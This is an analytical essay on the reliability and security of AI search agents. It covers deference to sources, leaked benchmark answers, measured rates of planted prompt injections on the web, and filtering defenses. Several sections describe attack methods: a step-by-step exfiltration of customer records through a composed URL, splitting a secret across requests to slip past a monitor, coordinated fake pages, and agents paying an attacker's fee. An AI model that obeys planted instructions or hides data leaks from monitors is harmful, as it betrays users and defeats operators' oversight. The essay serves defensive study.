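### When the source knows better

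Most of these tests gave the models false text, so a model that ignored everything it read would have scored best. Such a model would be useless for looking up last week's prices. A fair test of deference also has to include sources that are right when the model is wrong.

The earlier example of an agent that is 90% sure and pages that are right 80% of the time follows a general rule. If there are only two possible answers and the source's errors are independent of the agent's, the agent should trust whichever is more likely to be right on that question. If the agent is 60% sure and the source is 90% reliable, switching to the source's answer when they disagree will be right about 86% of the time and will replace a correct answer with a wrong one the other 14%.

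By this rule, much of the deference in Jeripity Venkata's test was reasonable. GPT-5.5 knew 62% of the answers, so without further information about a question, it should follow any source that is right more often than that. A decent encyclopedia is well above that level. Luo, Rath and colleagues used questions that every model could answer at least 80% of the time, so a source would need to be right more often than that to deserve the same trust.

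*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) compares ways of settling conflicts between a source and a model's memory when either may be right. Methods that always favour the source score very poorly when the source is wrong. One method that favours the model's memory doesn't improve its score when the source is right. Letting the model choose doesn't help much, because it follows wrong sources almost as often as the methods that always favour the source.

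The paper's method has a setting for how far to trust retrieved text. The method helped most when the model had useful knowledge and the text was unreliable, as with the altered names, years and places in ClashEval, a test from 2024. On housing law questions, the model was wrong 60% of the time and the retrieved text was at least partly right, so the best setting was close to simply following the text. On drug doses, both the model and the altered text were usually wrong, so there was little correct information to combine. To choose a sensible setting, an operator needs to know roughly how reliable the model and the sources are in that field.

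To some extent, models can tell when to defer. In the two-turn version of Jeripity Venkata's test, Claude and GPT-5.5 accepted about 95% of false sentences about obscure subjects and about 71% of those about well-known ones. They were right to resist more where they knew more, but 71% is still very high. Gemini hardly distinguished between the two kinds of subject. When Luo, Rath and colleagues ran their office tasks with accurate documents, the models raised far fewer objections than they did with false ones, so they weren't objecting at random.

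Models seem worse at recognising when their knowledge is out of date. A keynote published as *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that sources persuaded models least on facts that change over time or that people dispute. Resisting a single source can be sensible on a disputed matter, but models should be easier to persuade about facts that change, such as who holds an office, because that is where their own knowledge is most likely to be out of date.

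Jeripity Venkata found no such pattern using a related measure, how often editors had revised a subject's entry in the database Wikidata. But the subjects were mostly finished creative works, and facts such as who directed a film stay the same even if editors revise the entry often. The finding in the keynote may therefore apply only to facts that change.

Models also make limited use of signs of a source's quality. Luo, Rath and colleagues presented the same false claims as a casual social media post, an encyclopedia-style article and a formal paper. Sonnet 5 became less willing to do the task as the document became more formal and detailed, while the other models changed little. The right response is unclear, because a formal paper is usually a better source than a post but also gives a careful reader more to check.

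A newer source isn't always better. When Xie and colleagues replaced a 2025 copy of Wikipedia with one from 2018, average accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 71.4% to 71.1%. Presumably, most of the answers hadn't changed. A page's date matters a great deal for a ticket price but hardly at all for a tiger's litter size, so an agent needs to recognise whether the fact it is looking up is likely to change.

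An operator could have the agent write down its answer and its confidence before it searches. In Jeripity Venkata's test, GPT-5.5 accepted 84.0% of false sentences when it had answered earlier in the conversation, down from 98.4% when it hadn't. The same step might also make an agent keep outdated answers. The test couldn't show this because it contained no deliberate corrections. It would be safer to use the written answer to detect disagreements with sources, then have the agent look for a second, independent source before choosing.

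### Copied answers

An agent can copy a correct conclusion that it couldn't have reached on its own, and a test that checks only the final answer won't detect this. This matters most for benchmarks, because researchers often publish the questions and answers online, where an agent with search can find them.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of contamination. At the mildest level, the search results include URLs that reveal the benchmark's name or the question number. At the next, the agent finds material about the question that narrows down where to look. At the most severe, it finds a page containing both the question and the answer, so it can copy the answer instead of researching it.

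A small leak of benchmark answers can noticeably raise a score. Suppose an agent can solve half the questions in a benchmark and finds the published answers to 10% of all the questions, regardless of difficulty. It would have got half of those wrong, so its score rises from 50% to 55%.

More searching gives an agent more chances to find a leaked answer. Two of the BrowseComp runs by Liu, Wang and colleagues averaged 14 and 87 searches per question, and the run with more searches scored almost twice as high. If each search had a one-in-1,000 chance of turning up the answer page, a rate invented for illustration, an agent would find it for 1.4% of questions with 14 searches and 8.3% with 87. Even rare leaks could therefore account for part of the apparent benefit of allowing more searches.

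A model's memory can also distort these scores. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) asks in its subtitle whether search agents are searching or "just verifying what they already know". Gemini 2.5 Pro answered only twice as many BrowseComp questions with search as without tools, so it may have already known up to half of the answers it got right. Confirming a remembered answer is a good use of search for a user, but it inflates a score meant to measure how well an agent finds information.

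Researchers can detect remembered answers by running the same model without tools, but they have to examine the pages the agent read to detect copied answers.

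## How often agents meet hostile pages

A web page can contain wrong facts, and it can also contain instructions planted by an attacker, which is called indirect prompt injection. The attack is possible because a model receives the user's request and the page's text in the same context, where nothing reliably separates instructions from material to read. The attacker never contacts the model directly, and the user usually doesn't see the planted text.

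Exposure means that a hostile page reaches the model's context, and a hijack means that the model carries out an instruction planted in the page. A model can read such an instruction and continue with its task. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can also ignore the instruction and still do harm by recommending something based on made-up evidence.

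Attacks on agents that operate a browser often require the agent to click something, but a search agent only has to read a planted instruction to be exposed, as Luo and colleagues note in their survey of deep research agents. How often that happens depends on how many pages contain such instructions, which pages agents open, and how much of each page the harness passes to the model.

### Planted instructions in 1.2 billion pages

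*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) gives the best estimate of how common hostile pages are. The study searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. This sample contained 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). The search covered both the pages and their HTTP headers, the technical notes that a server sends with a page and that browsers don't display.

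The search produced 27,860 matches. Two reviewers removed tutorials, code samples and news articles that only discussed such attacks. They accepted every match in a header, reasoning that such phrases have no ordinary use there. This left 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages.

| Who placed the instruction | Instructions | Pages | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 7,491 | 179 |
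| A contributor to a platform, such as an employer posting a job | 2,124 | 2,058 | 25 |
| A user leaving a comment or a post | 220 | 127 | 81 |

On most affected pages, the site's own operator wrote the instructions, often to deter the crawlers and scrapers that collect text for AI companies. Very few of the pages contain instructions that outsiders inserted into someone else's site. An agent looking something up for a user may read instructions meant for crawlers and scrapers.

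To study the aims of these instructions, the researchers added 3,312 more they found through two search engines for internet-connected servers. An instruction can have more than one aim, so the figures below add up to more than the total of 15,387 instructions.

| Aim | Instructions | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
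| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, a source or a person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets | 13 | 10 |

Only some of these instructions would seriously harm a user. The disruptive group includes 157 with damaging commands, such as deleting files or databases. Together with the promotional instructions and the attempts to extract secrets, these make up about 11% of the total. The rest would mostly waste the agent's time or spoil an answer, though an instruction meant to protect copyright may still block a summary that the user needs.

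### From pages to hijacked tasks

Dividing 9,676 pages by 1.2 billion gives about 8 affected pages per million. In the earlier example of an agent that makes twenty searches, ten results per search would mean 200 page reads. If the agent picked those pages at random from the crawl, its chance of reading at least one affected page would be

1 − (1 − 0.000008)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.16%

A million such tasks would lead to about 1,600 exposures. The number of hijacks depends on how often models comply. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 different planted instructions by asking 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received each page in four formats: plain text, HTML, a snapshot that kept the page's structure, and the server's raw response with its headers.

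| Format and models | Compliance | Hijacks per million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Raw response, all models | 0.2% | about 3 |
| HTML or snapshot, all models | 1.1% | about 18 |
| Plain text, all models | 3.9% | about 63 |
| Plain text, small models | 8.0% | about 130 |

If serious attacks were as common in Common Crawl as in the combined collection, about 180 of the 1,600 exposures would involve one, and at most about 14 of those would end in a hijack.

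The researchers think the rates are lower because code and structure reveal that a passage is hidden, whereas in plain text it looks like any other sentence. But some of the difference comes from models failing to finish. They produced errors on 20.3% of the HTML pages and 25.8% of the raw responses, largely because the input was too long for some models. Excluding those runs raises compliance only to about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for raw responses, so structure still seems to help.

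The figure of 1,600 exposures also holds only if the harness passes the whole page to the model, and many harnesses don't. About 70% of the instructions in the combined collection were in parts of a page or response that browsers never display, such as headers, comments and metadata. Of the 12,075 instructions found in Common Crawl, 5,408 were in headers.

Hidden text can still be harmful. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a small test with a fake council page about bin collections. The page contained six instructions for AI assistants, one in plain view and five concealed in different ways. The programs that extract text from a page ignored its styling, so they kept three of the concealed instructions: one in white text on a white background, one in a block that browsers would not display, and one in a one-pixel element. They dropped the other two, which were in a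 code comment and an image description. The three they kept reached the model as ordinary text, along with the visible instruction. A person would have seen that the service cost £52, while the model also received an instruction to say that it was free.

Only about a third of the instructions in Common Crawl were in the ordinary page elements that a text-extraction program keeps. An agent that reads extracted text would therefore have about 500 to 600 exposures per million tasks instead of 1,600. But the highest estimate of hijacks may not fall with the number of exposures, because the plain-text pages in the compliance test had probably lost some of their planted instructions in the same way. If so, the 8% result already includes pages where the model had no instruction to follow.

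Under this model, an agent's chance of meeting a hostile page rises almost in proportion to the number of pages it reads. At ten results per search, the Gemini agents in the earlier BrowseComp experiment would have a chance of about 0.11% per question with 14 searches and 0.7% with 87. If an operator responds to a lower search fee by letting agents search six times as much, the chance rises about sixfold, from a very low level.

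### What other scans have found

Google has searched several monthly editions of Common Crawl for similar phrases. Its Gemini model sorted the matches, and people checked the results. Most matches were educational material about prompt injection. The real attempts were mainly pranks, advice on how to summarise the site, and efforts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. A few tried to steal data or delete a user's files, but these were crude, and many looked like experiments by individual site owners.

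The number of malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though Google did not publish the underlying counts. Google expects further growth as agents become more valuable targets and attackers automate their work. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reported Google's findings with similar ones from the security company Forcepoint, and described the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps. The trend may be real, but even if ten times as many pages were affected, an agent that reads 200 random pages would have only a 1.6% chance of exposure.

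Attacks look more destructive in *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), in which Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes what it found in the company's own telemetry. Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2% of the attackers' aims it recorded, while damaging commands were only about 1% of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues collected. Unit 42 also found 37.8% of attacks in plainly visible text, compared with under 2% in the academic study.

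The sources of the data probably explain much of the gap. A crawl picks up whatever it can reach, including thousands of pages where one operator has repeated the same joke. A security company's telemetry probably over-represents sites that already look suspicious. Unit 42 doesn't give the total number of pages it examined, so its figures show what kinds of attack exist but not how often an agent would meet one. One of its cases was a scam advertisement with hidden text meant to get the ad past an AI reviewer. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of that kind of attack working on a deployed system.

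*Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026), a newer scan, covers only the headers of 217 million responses from the September 2026 crawl. Andrews did the work for Signals Corps, a company that sells security tools for agents. Headers addressed to AI systems came from 7,959 sites, and nearly all of them only pointed to another resource, such as a file written for agents. Only 30 sites sent injection attempts, and 22 of those were pranks. In a separate scan of such files on 113,457 sites, the company found two attempts. Andrews counted sites, not pages, so the result can't replace the estimate of 8 per million, but it gives no sign that injection through headers has become common.

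All of these scans are incomplete. Khodayari and colleagues call their figure a lower bound because a search for known phrases misses instructions that are disguised, written in most other languages or placed inside images. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and pages behind a login. A site can also show a planted instruction only to AI agents and send an ordinary page to everyone else, including the archive's crawler. The headers in Andrews's data show that this would be feasible, since of the 139 sites that reported whether they had classified the visitor as an AI bot, 136 had classified the crawler as one.

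### Agents don't read at random

The 9,676 affected pages are on only 285 sites, an average of 34 per site. Most agents will never open any of these sites, but one that works through listings on an affected job board may read several planted instructions in an afternoon. If an agent that opens one affected page typically reads four more on the same site, the roughly 1,600 exposures in a million tasks would occur in only about 320 of them.

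Khodayari and colleagues also found the lowest rates of affected pages among the 10,000 most popular domains and much higher rates beyond the 100,000th. Search engines tend to favour well-known sites, so an ordinary query may well carry less risk than visiting pages at random. However, rates were raised for job listings, shopping and web hosting, even among some popular sites, and people might plausibly send an agent to such sites. The instructions also tend to persist. About two-thirds of the affected pages that the researchers could find in an archive from a year earlier already contained an instruction.

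However, a high search rank doesn't guarantee a good page. In *SafeSearch*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) checked 8,933 top-ranked results for queries like those of ordinary users and found that 380 (4.3%) came from content farms or similar sites. If the same rate held for all 200 results in the example, the agent would read about nine such pages per task. That makes them more than 5,000 times as common as pages with planted instructions were in the crawl, so most users are far more likely to have a problem with an unreliable page than with a hidden command. The unreliable pages are not attacks on the model, and most are probably just shallow.

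The random model fails most clearly when attackers steer agents to their pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler discovered. In both, the attackers manipulated search rankings to make agents more likely to find their pages. One page posed as the documentation of a software library and told coding agents to pay $3 for a licence, with the money going to the attacker. The other imitated a service that tracks cryptocurrency holdings and told agents to treat it as the genuine one. When Zscaler tested 26 models on the first page in its own test environment, four made the payment, but the report doesn't give the number of agents that found either page in ordinary use.

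Most planted text would go unread unless it ranked well in search results. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, added malicious text to 11 standard document collections and ran natural queries against them. The search systems never returned the malicious text unless the researchers had adapted it to the query. When they added a short passage optimised for a particular query, the systems returned the text nearly every time, and preparing it cost as little as 21 cents per query. These systems matched documents by similarity of meaning. A live web search engine can also use a site's reputation and the links to it, so this method would probably work less often.

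The attacker pays that cost once for each query, however many agents later send it, so each successful page gains potential readers as agents search more. Cheaper searches could therefore increase exposure by leading each agent to read more pages and by giving attackers more reason to write pages for agents. The second effect is an inference that none of the scans tested.

For targeted pages, the sum has to start from searches:

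chance of exposure per search = share of searches that attackers target × chance that a crafted page reaches the results

Suppose attackers have written a page for one search in 10,000, and such a page reaches the results 90% of the time. An agent that makes twenty searches then has a 0.18% chance of exposure, almost the same as if it read pages at random. If it works in a field where attackers target one search in 100, the chance is about 17%. The share of searches that attackers target affects this estimate more than anything else, and these studies don't provide it.

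Extra searches may also be riskier than the first few. A broad query usually has many good pages competing for the top places, but an agent's queries become narrower as it follows up details, so a crafted page has less competition. Dong and colleagues similarly consider unusual questions without a settled answer more likely to lead to low-quality sources.

### Filtering results before the model reads them

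An operator can try to filter crafted pages out of search results before they reach the model. Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested such a filter in *SearchInject*, using 5,183 scientific abstracts and 300 queries. For each query, they made four hostile pages, each using a different method to gain a high rank, which gave 1,200 cases for each of three ranking methods. They recorded exposure whenever the hostile page was among the ten results that would go to the model.

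| Ranking method | Exposure without filter | Exposure with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Matching words (BM25) | 94.1% | 15.8% |
| Matching words and related terms | 91.6% | 15.1% |
| Matching related terms (LSA) | 84.5% | 13.8% |

The filter gives each of the 100 highest-ranked candidate pages a risk score. The score combines the page's relevance to the query, signs of search manipulation such as heavy repetition or copied text, and how much the page reads like an instruction. The filter drops all pages that score above a threshold and moves up the next-ranked ones until it has ten.

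Checking for only one kind of sign worked less well than the combined filter, which barely affected the ranking of legitimate pages. Checking only for manipulation cut exposure to about 14% but damaged that ranking. Checking only for instructions did little damage but left exposure at 42%. The comparison is rough because the researchers did not set the three versions to remove the same share of harmless pages.

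The filter's threshold was set to remove at most 0.5% of harmless results, and on new queries it removed about 0.6%. Hostile pages are so rare that nearly everything the filter removes would still be harmless. A million tasks with 200 page reads each would make 200 million page reads. At the crawl's rate, about 1,600 of those pages would contain planted instructions, while the filter would remove about 1.2 million harmless ones, or about 750 for every hostile page. An operator can accept this if another good page replaces each one removed, but a person who had to review every removal would almost never find an attack.

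The error rate could be higher still on the open web, because recipes, software manuals and government forms tell the reader to do things, which scientific abstracts rarely do. Google's trouble with articles about prompt injection suggests that a filter might also wrongly remove those articles, which a security researcher's agent would need.

The exposure figures also depend on an artificial setting. A crafted page had to outrank only 5,183 abstracts, which is much less competition than it would face on the web, and the test ignored links, publishers' reputations and the age of pages. The range of 85% to 94% is a fair measure of exposure when ranking depends on the text alone, but it is probably far above what an attacker could expect from a commercial search engine.

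The test was easier for the filter than real use would be. All four methods of gaining rank had appeared in its training data, although the queries and the types of instruction were new. Zhou and colleagues also fixed the pages in advance, whereas real attackers could test pages against the filter and keep whatever got through. Even so, pages that opened with a summary tailored to the query got past the filter 21% to 23% of the time, and instructions that resembled ordinary questions did so in up to half of cases.

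The study does not show that the filter prevents hijacks. In a follow-up, the researchers gave two small models 104 cases in which the hostile page had ranked in the top five. The filter removed the page in 83 of them, but the researchers could not confirm any hijacks even without the filter. A few answers looked like successful attacks at first but did not contain what the hostile instruction had asked for. The models may have been too weak to carry out some of the instructions, since they answered only 38% to 52% of the unaltered questions correctly. The researchers had also left out instructions involving fraud and malware.

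If the filter worked equally well on the web, it would cut the 0.18% chance of exposure in the targeted example to about 0.03%. An operator would have to weigh that reduction against the cost of running the filter on every search. It may not be worth it for an agent that only answers questions about football. The case is stronger for an agent that handles payments or looks up software documentation, a kind of query that Zscaler found attackers writing pages for.

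A simpler measure is to give the model only what a person would see. The harness can load the page as a browser does and discard text that is too small, covered up or the same colour as its background. About 87% of the instructions in the combined collection were not visible to people when the researchers looked, so this would block most known instructions. However, loading a page in full takes longer than extracting its text. This measure also would not stop visible attacks, which made up more than a third of Unit 42's sample, and attackers could respond by writing more of them.

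## What a hostile page can make an agent do

Some hostile pages will get past any filter and into the model's context. Such a page can make the agent give a false answer, which does harm only if someone relies on it. The page can also make the agent take a harmful action, such as sending a file to a stranger. Further searches may expose a false claim, but they can't bring back a file the agent has already sent.

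### One planted page among real results

Dong and colleagues measured how often a single bad page corrupts an agent's answer. They wrote 300 test cases, 60 for each of five risks: advertising, bias, harmful advice, planted instructions and misinformation. Each case has a harmless question, such as which antivirus software best stops ransomware, and guidelines for writing a fake page meant to corrupt the answer. The search tool returned five real Google results, and the researchers added the fake page to the end of the list only on the agent's first search, so an agent that kept searching had a chance to find better evidence.

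They ran 17 models in up to three kinds of harness. The simplest searches once for the user's exact words. The second lets the model choose its own searches. The third, a deep research harness, splits the question into parts, searches for each and reviews the findings before writing. The attack success rate is the share of runs in which the answer contained the intended harm. The highest rate was 90.5%, for GPT-4.1-mini in the simplest harness.

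The table shows how the rate changed between the simplest harness and the deep research harness.

| Model | All five risks | Planted instructions | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.5% → 57.4% | 88.9% → 9.4% | 96.7% → 77.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.5% → 45.8% | 91.1% → 14.6% | 93.9% → 64.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.1% → 44.7% | 79.4% → 16.3% | 92.7% → 70.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.8% → 30.6% | 75.6% → 8.9% | 75.0% → 37.4% |

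Stronger models did much better. GPT-5's rate fell from 18.4% with one fixed search to 5.0% when it chose its own searches. Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 19.8% to 4.6%, the lowest rate in the study. Part of the drop may come from runs in which the model chose not to search and so never saw the page. Both models are now more than a year old.

The 90.5% rate for GPT-4.1-mini covers only pages that had already fooled another model, so it isn't the chance that any bad page will fool GPT-4.1-mini. The researchers generated 2,590 cases and kept only those in which the fake page fooled Qwen3-8B, a small model that answered safely without the page. About 12% of all cases passed this filter, but under 7% of those with planted instructions did. The filter makes sense, since a page that fools no model may just be badly written.

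An attacker can select pages in the same way. Dong and colleagues took a separate set of advertising cases and picked out those that fooled GPT-5-mini at its lowest reasoning setting. With more reasoning, GPT-5-mini still failed on 31% of them, compared with 6% of the cases that had fooled only Qwen3-8B. An attacker who tests pages against a strong model can therefore expect to fool it more often than its average failure rate suggests.

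In other respects the test was easy on the agents. The fake pages were not adapted to any particular model, and the model that wrote them was not told to make them persuasive. Asking for persuasive pages raised the success rate, as did putting the page first in the results (94.6%, up from 90.5%). Small differences between the figures mean little, because results varied between runs. When GPT-4.1-mini chose its own searches, the success rate against it was 77.8% in the main test and 66.6% in a separate check that used the same page-writing model.

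Search can make a model's answers riskier even without an attacker. Dong and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B 1,000 yes-or-no health questions with and without ordinary Google results, and its answer changed on 46 of them. Most of those changes were toward accepting a risky treatment, often after the model had read a source such as a personal blog.

### Whether further searches dilute the page

Attacks succeeded less often with deep research for all four models in the table, and the drop was much larger for planted instructions than for misinformation. One likely reason is that the report-writing step works from answers written in earlier steps. Those steps can drop an instruction to insert some phrase, but they pass on a false claim because it looks like a finding.

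A deep research agent also reads more pages, which raises its chance of meeting a hostile one. Its overall risk falls only if

fall in success per hostile page > rise in exposure

Success fell by a factor of 5 to 9 for planted instructions, but only 1.3 to 2 for misinformation. If exposure rises in proportion to the number of pages read, an agent that reads five times as many pages would face about the same risk from planted instructions, or somewhat less, but 2.5 to 4 times the risk from misinformation. This estimate is rough because the harnesses differ in more than how much they search. Still, it suggests that extra searching can make the agent less reliable overall, even though each bad page becomes less dangerous.

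Dilution also requires the agent to keep searching after it reads the page. Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* used 641 BrowseComp questions and, for each, a document written to support a wrong answer. The researchers added this document to the results of one of the first five searches made by OpenAI's two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and 120B. About 80% of the final answers exactly matched the planted one, whichever search returned the document. Accuracy fell from just over 20% to almost zero.

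After reading the document, the agents also searched less and reported more confidence in their answers. According to Salesforce, they switched from looking for an answer to trying to confirm the one they had, and gave it even when they found no support for it. In one illustration, the planted document says that Google bought Instagram but credits Instagram's later growth to Facebook's strategy, a contradiction that a careful reader would notice.

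When Salesforce mixed the documents into a collection of more than 100,000 clean ones and had agents search for them, the larger model gave the planted answer 22.9% of the time. If the model still gave that answer in 80% of the cases where it read the planted document, it must have found the document for about 29% of the questions. That rate is probably much higher than it would be on the web, because each planted document closely matched its question and the collection was tiny by comparison. The questions were also so hard that the agent seldom had a correct answer to weigh against the planted one.

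A hostile page is probably most dangerous just before the agent stops searching. Dong and colleagues forced agents to search exactly three times and found that a fake page did more harm in the third search than in the first. The third search was also the last, so no later result could correct the page. Salesforce, by contrast, found little difference between the first search and the fifth, and its larger model recovered slightly more often when the hostile document came late. Its agents could keep searching after they saw the document, and by the fourth or fifth search they had collected other evidence.

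An operator could respond by requiring one more search after the agent has settled on an answer. This is affordable, since the twenty-first search in the earlier example cost about 7 cents in tokens with Claude Fable 5.2. The extra search would help most if its query came from the user's original question, because a query built from the hostile page's wording is more likely to lead to other pages by the same attacker.

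Attackers can also deliberately delay an attack. *The Long Con on the Web* (2026) describes sites that give a coding agent several pages of genuine help before the page that defrauds it. A check that covered only a site's first pages would approve the site.

### Pages that agree with each other

If one of six search results is planted, a sixth of the pages the agent reads are hostile. If the agent then makes nine more searches that each return five clean results, the share drops to one page in 51. *Breadcrumbing Search Agents* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which Luo and colleagues describe in their survey, presents an attack that prevents this dilution by adding one planted entry to the results of every query. The share then stays at a sixth, and after ten searches the agent has ten planted pages that agree with each other.

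According to the survey, a single hostile page often failed because the agent followed up on it and compared sources, but coordinated entries raised the attack's success rate significantly. The attacker in this study is unusually powerful, because adding entries to every list of results requires something like a paid advertising slot, a compromised connection or a malicious search tool. An operator who switches to an unfamiliar search company to save a fraction of a cent gives that company the same ability.

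Most attackers can only publish pages, but they can publish many. Luo and colleagues also describe a study by Bi and colleagues that hid 770 fake pages among 72,039 clean ones. In the mildest version the fake pages were isolated, and in the strongest they cited each other. The ten agents tested were worse at recognising suspicious evidence when the fake pages supported each other. Searching more made the agents more likely to resist the false claim in the end, but no better at spotting it. When prompted to verify claims, they checked more but made few corrections.

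Coordinated pages can look different from one another. *EcoGEO* (2026) builds a network of pages about one product to test shopping agents. The entry page resembles a buying guide and links to pages styled as specifications, expert comment, market news and user discussion. All the pages repeat the same features, uses and limitations. An agent that judges independence by style would count five kinds of source, though one author wrote them all.

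The earlier example of an agent that is 90% sure of its answer shows how much this matters. Its odds of being right start at 9 to 1. If each page is right 80% of the time and there is only one alternative answer, every independent page that disagrees divides those odds by four:

| Pages that disagree | Agent's chance of being right, independent pages | Agent's chance of being right, one author |
|---|---|---|
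| 1 | 69% | 69% |
| 2 | 36% | 69% |
| 3 | 12% | 69% |

An agent that counts pages should switch its answer after the second one, while an agent that counts authors should keep its answer however many copies it reads. Cross-checking therefore protects an agent when the sources have different owners and evidence, such as a manufacturer's manual and a regulator's test. Five reviews that could all be based on one press release add much less protection.

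Language models make fake pages easy to write, so the number of pages that support a claim is a poor guide to whether it is true. Dong and colleagues and Salesforce both used language models to write their fake pages. Even a page with a trustworthy owner may contain text written by an attacker. In WARP, another study in the survey, researchers changed about 13 words on a forum or question-and-answer page that research agents already retrieved often. Three open-source agents then retrieved the edited page in 57% to 76% of simulated runs and cited it in 38% to 51% of their reports.

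Luo and colleagues' own attack, "agenda seeding", introduces an invented measure for comparing products, which the agent may then adopt. It gives no instructions and doesn't claim that the attacker's product is better. In 3,520 simulated research runs, the attack made that product the top recommendation in 16% to 28% of reports, while planted instructions with the same budget had almost no effect. Checking the facts about each product would not expose the attack, because the false part is the idea that the measure matters. Labelling each criterion's source helped without making the reports worse, but it stopped helping when the researchers planted the measure on several sites.

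These results come from simulations. None of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed tested this kind of poisoning from start to finish on a commercial deep research product.

### From a false answer to a harmful action

A false answer can cause a loss when a person acts on it. Dong and colleagues cite a developer who used code that ChatGPT had taken from an unreliable GitHub page. The code exposed the developer's private key, and the developer lost about $2,500. An agent with permission to run code could have made the same mistake without any person involved.

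An attacker needs three things to steal information through an agent: private data the agent can access, a way to get the agent to read the attacker's text, and a way to send the data out. The blogger Simon Willison has called this combination the "lethal trifecta". For example, the private data could be a company's customer records, and the attacker's text could be on a web page the agent reads while looking up shipping rates.

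1. A search returns the attacker's page.
2. The page tells the agent to confirm the rate by opening an address on the attacker's site, with the customer's account number added to the end.
3. The agent looks up the number in the records.
4. The harness requests the address, and the attacker's server logs it. The attacker now has the number, even if no page exists at that address.

Removing any one of the three conditions stops the theft. Without access to the records, the agent has nothing to send. If it reads only trusted sites, it is unlikely to see the instruction. If it can't open an address it has composed, it can't send the number this way. The agent needs no email or upload tool, because requesting a page already sends information. Luo and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a website's hidden instructions made a search agent retrieve sensitive company data and send it out through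 web requests. An image link in the final report can also leak data when the reader's software loads the image.

A search query also carries data out, but to the search company. An attacker who merely owns a web page doesn't see it, unless they can also observe the search service or the connection to it. (Ordinary queries can reveal private matters too, without any planted instruction.)

It is hard to block every way an agent can leak data. Anthropic's fetch tool opens only addresses that already appear in the conversation, so the agent can't compose an address that contains a secret. But a page could in principle offer ten links, one for each digit, and tell the agent to open those that spell out a code, using four requests for a four-digit code. *Silent Egress* (2026) tests a related method: the agent splits a secret into four fragments and sends each in its own request, so a monitor that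 searches for the whole secret finds nothing. Cheap search could help hide such requests, since four extra ones are harder to notice among a hundred than among five.

Limiting web search doesn't remove all untrusted text either. *Conartist* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, also plants its instructions in emails, database records, shared files and reviews of hotels and flights.

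Other attacks don't need private data. A page can get an agent to pay for something, or simply to waste its operator's money. Luo and colleagues report that this "wallet draining" was among the highest-rated risks for research agents in an evaluation called Agent-Fence. It is hard to detect because these agents are supposed to look deeper into a subject. If a page led the Fable 5.2 agent to make 100 searches instead of 20, its cached input bill would rise from $1.19 to about $9.95, while Ceramic's fees would come to 2.5 cents. Operators can protect themselves by limiting the number of searches, since near-free search doesn't prevent this increase.

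### Training models to resist

Developers train models to ignore instructions in the material they read, then test them with adaptive attackers, who change their approach after each failure. Anthropic, for instance, tested its browser extension with an attacker that tries and combines many techniques known to work. Developers report how often the attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts.

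The table combines results for Anthropic's models from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat's coverage of Opus 4.6, and The Decoder's later report on Opus 5. The security company Gray Swan ran the benchmarks named after it.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (2025) | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
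| | | 10 | 33.6% |
| | | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Operating a screen, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| | | 200 | 78.6% |
| | Operating a screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| | Coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, general | 15 | 5.5% |
| Fable 5 | Gray Swan, general | 15 | 2.8% |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan, general | 15 | 2.0% |

In the 2025 benchmark, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had rates as high as 92%, but that is weak evidence about either company's current models. The two Gray Swan tests may also differ in difficulty, so some of the drop from 33.6% to 2.0% may not be progress. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is more reliable. Anthropic likewise reports that Opus 5's largest safety gains for agents were in resisting planted instructions.

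Attacks on Opus 5 also failed in all 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. The Decoder adds that the near-immunity applies to Anthropic's own software, and an operator with a different harness may not get the same protection.

The number of attempts matters even though a web page usually gets only one chance with each agent, because an attacker can test versions privately on an ordinary paid account and publish only the one that works. If attempts on Opus 4.5 had been independent, at least one of 100 would have succeeded 99% of the time instead of 63%. Some of the defended cases evidently resisted every attempt, while others failed after repeated attempts.

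Even a low hijack rate can produce many hijacks when agents run many tasks. In the earlier example, attackers target one search in 100 and their page reaches the results 90% of the time, so an agent that makes twenty searches has a 16.5% chance of exposure. If 2% of those exposures led to a hijack, a million such tasks would produce about 3,300 hijacks.

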